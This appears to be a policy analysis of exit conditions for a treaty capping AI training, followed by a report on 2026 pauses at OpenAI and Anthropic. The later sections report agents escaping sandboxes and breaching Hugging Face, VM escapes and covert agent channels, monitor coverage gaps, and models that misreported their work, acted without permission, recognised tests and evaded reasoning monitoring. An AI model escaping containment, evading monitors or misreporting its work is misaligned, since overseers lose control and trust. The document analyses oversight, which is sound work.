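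| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Equal weights (of 8) | Finke's ranking (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 4 | 9 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 5 | 9 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 3 | 7 |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 4 | 11 |
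| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low | 3 | 8 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 4 | 13 |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | 3 to 7 | 7 to 19 |

With equal weights, a fixed time limit scores higher than the other fully graded conditions. Under Finke's ranking, progress in preparedness comes first. This category includes safety research and society's readiness for cyberattacks and economic upheaval. Governments using the same grades could therefore reasonably choose different exit conditions, depending on how much they fear AI.

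Some of Finke's grades are doubtful. He grades preparedness medium for verifiability, yet he considers how to tell whether it has progressed enough an open problem. A low grade would cut its weighted score from 13 to 11, the same as the score for the absence of incidents. He grades the absence of incidents medium for accuracy, despite calling it weak evidence. He also describes the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but grades it medium in the table.

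The last row matters most for his recommendation, because he would leave the conditions to a later decision, and nobody can assess their accuracy until they are written.

### Expert councils and a joint laboratory

Signatories could measure preparedness by appointing a council of AI safety experts and raising the cap when the council approved. Finke considers two questions that signatories might ask the council. The broad one is how likely a catastrophe, such as human extinction, would be over perhaps 25 years. As he words the rule, the agreement would end if a catastrophe was substantially less likely with the agreement than without it. That is backwards, since the agreement would end exactly when it was working. He presumably means that it should end unless the difference is substantial.

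Even with the wording fixed, a government might worry more than the council about unemployment and less about rogue AI, or be willing to accept more risk. It would lose control over its own policy if the council's number were binding, which is a reason not to sign. If the council only advised, governments would keep that control, but the exit would again depend on them.

The narrow question is whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. Experts can agree that someone has solved a well-stated problem without agreeing on the chance of extinction. But the signatories would have to choose the right problems in advance, and researchers might solve all of them and still miss the danger that matters. Finke would also have each government publish a plan for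 handling job losses and international tension. It is easy to check whether a government has published a plan, but a published plan proves little about how ready the country is.

Another possible exit condition is the creation of a joint international AI project, which Finke, following Scher and colleagues, treats as a condition for relaxing the limits. Without competitors at the frontier, the project could decide how to divide its effort between capability and safety, while the cap still applied to everyone else.

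Other drafters would set up the laboratory at the start. Under Bilge's treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. The laboratory could then produce evidence about larger models while everyone else was still held to the lower limit. That evidence would arrive late if the laboratory were created only when the limits were about to loosen. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty would give an international research institute no exemption and would subject it to the same audits as a company.

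Either way, founding a project settles only who may go further. The project would still need rules for when to train its next model and when to stop. Finke also expects states to hesitate before creating a body that could become powerful compared with any one of them, which resembles Ball's fear of a monopoly. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out, even if everyone else agreed that the science was ready.

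### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends that the signatories adopt the cap first and write the exit conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The parties would have to accept them, so that neither the most relaxed governments nor the most worried ones could impose their own standard. If the parties could not settle on conditions after five years, they might agree to extend the treaty by two years or end it.

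Finke's model is the treaty system that protects the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments committed to research but not to any cut in emissions. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose the restrictions immediately and defer only the rule for loosening them. He thinks the organisation would also learn, while the cap is in place, how restrictions affect safety research, which should help it write better conditions.

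If the parties can agree on neither conditions nor an extension, the cap would apparently lapse. Finke does not spell this out, but he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", and an extension needs consent. A lapse by default favours governments that want to resume, especially those whose companies already have the chips for a large training run. Companies would also have built up an overhang by then.

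Whether the cap lapses or continues by default would influence the negotiations long before year five. Suppose one country would raise the cap once experts put the danger below 20%, another would wait until it was below 1%, and the new organisation proposes 5%. If the cap would lapse without agreement, the first country can reject 5% and hold out for 15%, because its more cautious partner would rather have a weak rule than none. If the cap would continue without agreement, the second country can hold out for 2%.

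A country that wants to be free of the cap might not bargain at all. The cap ends if the talks fail, but if the parties agree on a set of conditions, it presumably stays until somebody meets them, which could take many years. So a government that expects to gain from resuming development has a reason to make the talks fail, perhaps by disputing every draft on technical grounds. Governments did agree on limits in the ozone treaties, even though failure would have left them free of any. But scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica only two months after the signing in Vienna, which made delay much harder to defend, and a treaty on AI might need a comparable shock.

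Finke suggests that when unanimity looks too unlikely, a designated group of signatories could decide instead. This would help against a small state that blocked progress, but not in a dispute between the United States and China, since any workable group would include both. The treaty could also include a fallback from the start. If the signatories had not agreed on better conditions by year five, the cap could rise by a fixed, modest step each year while talks continued. Obstruction would then be less useful to a country hoping for a complete lapse and useless to one hoping for a permanent ban.

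Finke gives no calculation to support the five years. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Such a slowdown would require many decisions about which step to permit next, so it would depend even more than a pause on an agreed rule for making them.

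### The right to leave

A state can also escape a limit by leaving the treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for withdrawal. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, as the treaty provides or at any time if all parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that mention neither termination nor withdrawal. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to withdraw from the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN's position was that North Korea could leave only if every other party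 agreed. The parties to a Conditional AI Safety Treaty could face the same argument if negotiators left out a withdrawal clause.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke thinks the most likely example for AI is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. That argument would be hard to win, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and people drafting AI treaties already discuss this one at length. The International Court of Justice has also interpreted Article 62 narrowly. In 1997 it refused to let Hungary use the article to get out of a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

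Since the general rules offer so little, most arms-control treaties include their own withdrawal clause. It usually lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The state judges this for itself and needs nobody's approval, but it has to give notice and usually an explanation.

Finke adopts this clause, as do Scher and colleagues, but their notice periods serve opposite purposes. Finke wants a signatory to be able to leave before an outsider catches up. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% of which had shorter notice periods. But a country with idle chips could start training on the day its notice ran out. A great power would also judge for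 itself whether events were extraordinary, so Finke's treaty would never firmly bind it for more than four months.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would lose most of its reason to do so. During those months, it would have to move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes.

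Such a clause probably would not work against the United States or China, since either could withdraw and keep its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are difficult in practice. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, including switches inside data centres that would let each of the two countries permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could also need regular permission from several governments to keep running. Under either system, a country that left would lose much of its computing power, whether or not it cooperated.

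### How arms treaties ended

Finke surveys eight treaties or treaty systems on weapons and the environment and finds that none of them names an achievement that would end it. They mostly specify what happens if a state wants to leave before the goal is reached. The closest precedents for AI are the treaties that limited the number of a weapon or restricted who could have it.

| Treaty | Term in the text | Notice for leaving | What happened |
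|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference on extending it | Three months | Made indefinite in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
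| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Five years, renewed automatically | Six months | In force since 1990 |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Extended in 2021 and expired in February 2026 |

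Finke's summaries of earlier treaties contain some mistakes. He gives the Washington Naval Treaty a minimum duration of about 14 years, which is close, but says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, when it actually did so less than 13 years after the signing. He also lists six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three. The naval error affects his argument a little, because he cites that treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. The Washington treaty did allow parties to exit, and one party's exit ended the limits for all of them.

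His main finding still holds after these corrections, although START I and New START would each have ended early if a later agreement had replaced them. It is also less surprising than it sounds. Nobody wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to end once it had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because success meant that countries kept complying. An AI pause is supposed to end, so its drafters have few texts to copy.

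The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much the options given to the parties can matter. Many governments had been unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the negotiators set a first term of 25 years from 1970. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it could not choose to let the treaty lapse. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote, after agreeing on regular reviews and a set of disarmament goals. Under Finke's proposal, the parties would choose between extension and termination, which gives those who want to end the limit a much better starting position.

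North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the announcement that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one more day was necessary. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that did not stop its programme. An AI treaty could at least close this loophole by restarting the full notice period when a country revives a suspended withdrawal, since one day would be far too short for the other parties to react.

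The United States followed the withdrawal procedure when it left the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented his country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the right to withdraw. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. A legal withdrawal can still damage other agreements, and an AI treaty would probably be one of several.

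New START is the most direct warning for Finke's plan. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments extended it for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of not complying. The treaty allowed only one extension, and when that ran out in February 2026, no new treaty replaced it. Finke's two-year extension would create a similar deadline, with less time to prepare.

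The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for a numerical cap, has a safer default. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and its five-year term renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least six months before it runs out. If Finke's cap worked this way, the parties would still have to review it every five years, but a failure to agree would leave it in place. A government that wanted to end the cap would have to say so openly at least six months ahead, which would give the others time to offer it a rule for raising the cap instead.

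## What did AI companies require of themselves before resuming in 2026?

No AI treaty is in force, and the pauses in frontier training that have ended so far were ones that companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI stopped parts of its work in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic also stopped some of its work. Each company decided for itself when to resume.

### The summer halts at OpenAI

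OpenAI's pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The model often has tools such as a browser or a coding environment, so it can do more damage than a bad answer would. In July, OpenAI wrote that a new model built for long tasks often kept trying when it reached the limits of its test environment, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

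That same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with a possible route to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how this first stop ended. Engineers soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

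A second trigger followed on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's policy committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is less strict. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so OpenAI could keep working on a model at that level if it judged its safeguards sufficient.

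OpenAI also disclosed in the August post that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It didn't specify in the post how much evidence would be enough. On 26 August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) still described the run as on hold. OpenAI restarted it two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

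### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a configuration error let an OpenAI research model reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and that it asked a public chatbot questions after its search tool returned nothing useful.

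OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff missed that deadline by about two hours.

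OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had reached the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long, but OpenAI's statement gives 20 September.

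The public learned of OpenAI's restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. By then training had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause itself, so the public had no chance to question the decision before it took effect.

| | RL training halt, August | Largest planned RL run, August | Frontier training pause, September |
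|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of critical cyber ability in Astra | The same | A research model reached the internet |
| Stated condition or purpose | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Working safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |
| Evidence | New isolation rules, attacks on OpenAI's own environments, more monitoring | Smaller training runs and evaluations, as planned on 18 August | Attempts by AI agents to break out, followed by repairs |
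| Who judged it | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stayed restricted | The largest run, and many Astra and cyber jobs | RL runs with tools, which needed the new monitoring | Live internet access in frontier training, and the model involved |
| Length | Two weeks | At least ten days after the announcement | 11 days |

### Anthropic's partial halts

Anthropic wrote on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during evaluations of this kind. Neither halt stopped all of the company's training.

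Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations almost four weeks earlier. That halt is compatible with its stated belief, since a company can stop one kind of test and still consider its training safe. But whether a company appears to have paused depends heavily on what it chooses to call a pause. In November, Anthropic went further and announced that it would postpone pretraining.

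### What OpenAI's tests established

OpenAI's main evidence for the October restart came from attacks on its own systems. It used teams of AI agents built on its models with the strongest cyber abilities, gave them the code and settings of isolated copies of its infrastructure, and told them to break out of those copies. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape the virtual machines that separate a model from the underlying computer, and hidden ways for agents to communicate.

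OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's admission that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". The company fixed its own systems, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the software's makers.

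The company concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, or an easy one that would set off an alarm, so the case for resuming depended on monitoring as well as containment. Engineers often accept a standard like this because no system connected to anything else is perfectly sealed.

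The attackers in these tests were also existing models, while training is meant to produce a better one. OpenAI's response is to keep running such attacks during training. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says it has reserved substantial computing power for continuous tests of this kind. Its September guidelines also suggest using checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through a run) to look for gaps before training continues.

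OpenAI's monitoring system first checks a model's internal activity for warning signs, then passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers that examine the model's actions and reasoning. According to the August post, monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power spent on running the models under observation. When OpenAI replayed records of the July break-in, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

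A replay is an easy test because the designers already knew what they wanted to catch. The September incident is better evidence because it was new, and it came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The August safeguards did not contain the model. Monitoring caught the incident quickly, but the automatic stop failed. So at least one of the August conditions was too weak, or OpenAI had not applied it everywhere, and the company learned this only by resuming.

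The October conditions are stricter, but it will take time to find out whether they are strict enough. Suppose escapes of this kind had been happening at random about once every two months, roughly the gap between July and September. Even if the repairs had achieved nothing, the chance of two months without an escape would be e^−1, or 37%. OpenAI would need about six months without an escape to bring that chance down to 5%.

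### The evidence outsiders had checked

Before the September pause, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

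The reviewers also estimated that the monitoring system could cover 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. A problem at a random point in that traffic would therefore have had a 6% to 25% chance of falling outside the system's coverage. A model that could tell where the gaps were might avoid monitoring much more often than that.

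OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The fixes may have worked, as the review describes the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. But when METR and Redwood published their findings on 22 October, they said they had not verified the fixes. They were the two outside groups that knew the monitoring system best, and live training by then relied on the claim that no agent could easily escape unseen.

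The review's terms also limited what outsiders could learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed, though they expected future reviews to be more open.

OpenAI announced a larger programme on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, a check close to the one missing in October. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

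In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo explains that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

Several researchers think OpenAI's assessors get far less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for assessments like these and that it expects to deepen its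 relationships with the assessors. The assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

Von Arx's complaint matters especially for exits, because doubts about a decision to resume are more likely to turn up in messages between colleagues than in the company's documents, which usually explain why it made the decision.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI published its rules for future runs on 28 September, three days before it resumed. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

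The technical guidelines begin with alignment. Developers should check that their training data and graders do not reward models for cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they should also measure how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide reasoning that looks bad. For containment and monitoring, OpenAI recommends repeated attacks on the training environment, records that agents cannot alter, and live alerts.

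Several senior leaders would then review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the reviewers as the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, which would address the kind of delay seen in the manual stop on 20 September.

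Giving each leader a veto makes stopping the default, because a single refusal is enough. How much protection this adds depends on whether the reviewers notice different things. If each of three reviewers independently caught half of all flawed safety cases, one in eight would get past all three. But all three work for the same company and read the same document. If they all missed the same cases, half would get through, as with one reviewer.

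In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He would count it as an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if the safeguards stop it. After September, a company could block every known escape route and resume without explaining why its model had tried to escape. Under Mowshowitz's rule, the company would have to investigate the attempt. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but still not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

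OpenAI's guidelines include investigations of the causes of misaligned behaviour, but they cover only RL training and leave out what happens when employees or customers start using the model.

### A review at every stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's path from training to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, so each review is in effect a small exit condition. A model can be cleared for internal deployment and remain inside the company for months because it cannot pass the review for external deployment.

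During research, OpenAI depends heavily on isolation and monitoring because a model may not have finished its alignment training, and the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important as the model gains more access. The 2026 pauses could end without proof of alignment because a developer can rely on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model whose behaviour it does not yet trust.

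The approach avoids part of the evidence problem, but it works only if containment improves faster than the models' ability to defeat it. It also postpones the question of alignment, since a useful model eventually has to leave the sealed environment.

OpenAI's November account does not fully specify who decides. It says that the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review these judgements, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. The account does not list an outside assessor's approval as a condition for moving to the next stage.

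One restriction from September has outlasted the 11-day pause and has no end date. OpenAI now trains frontier models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, and it will keep them off the live internet until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not say what those improvements would be. OpenAI says training does not need the live internet, so the limit is easy to keep and likely to last. But if relying on stored pages became a handicap, OpenAI would have a reason to decide that its safeguards had improved.

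### The model that OpenAI withheld

Also in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said this was separate from the training pause and involved a different model, though many people connected the two. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

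Behavioural test results decided the matter here, but did not visibly do so when OpenAI ended its September pause. This decision was easier in one respect because the model already existed and testers could compare it directly with its predecessor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that such tests are imperfect, but describes a study in which models that scored better on a test still tended to behave better in real use. Tests can therefore help a company choose between two models even when they can't establish that either is safe.

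A company also gives up less by cancelling a release than by stopping research. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with RL and build later versions from it. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business.

OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of the tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. On these measures, the standard for release was closer to roughly matching the previous model than to being safe. Mowshowitz adds that similar scores may mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

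### Should the company that pauses decide when to resume?

OpenAI could restart quickly in part because it controlled everything that restarting depended on. Its engineers knew which jobs needed the internet, could rebuild the environment and could give their test agents the code. They could also resume work in stages, starting with safety research. An outside body would have needed weeks just to learn the system. METR and Redwood's findings described the system as it had been three months before they were published, and by then OpenAI had changed much of it.

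If a slow outside review were the only way to end a pause, companies might also become reluctant to start one, especially over weak signs of trouble. OpenAI paused because a model had asked a chatbot some questions, and it might have hesitated if restarting had required months of negotiation with a regulator.

Pauses that disrupt a company little may also be too easy to end. OpenAI said in August that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that pausing its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. At the end of September, Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear lead at the high end. None of this shows that OpenAI resumed too early. But the company could see what it lost with every extra day of testing, while most of the harm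 from a mistake might have fallen on others.

The pauses were short, but that isn't enough to show whether the standards were lax. A diligent team with a narrow problem would finish in a couple of weeks, and so would a team looking for an excuse to restart. A pass mark set in advance would distinguish the two. The August post lists the kinds of evidence OpenAI wanted but specifies no result that would have kept the largest run on hold. A phrase such as "trivially exploit" also lets the company decide how hard an escape has to be.

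Some officials want to take the decision away from OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. This would be a conditional pause that outsiders decide when to end, though the request also includes demands about selling the product to children, and Mowshowitz was unsure that the lawsuit had merit. California sued in November, alleging some 80 incidents and a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. In response to Florida, OpenAI said it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

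Outside checks can be quicker than a lawsuit or a full assessment. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and a pause that waited for work of that kind would last about eleven times as long as September's. Checking only the repairs would be a far smaller job, because METR and Redwood already knew which weaknesses they had found and could have repeated those tests on the patched system before OpenAI resumed training.
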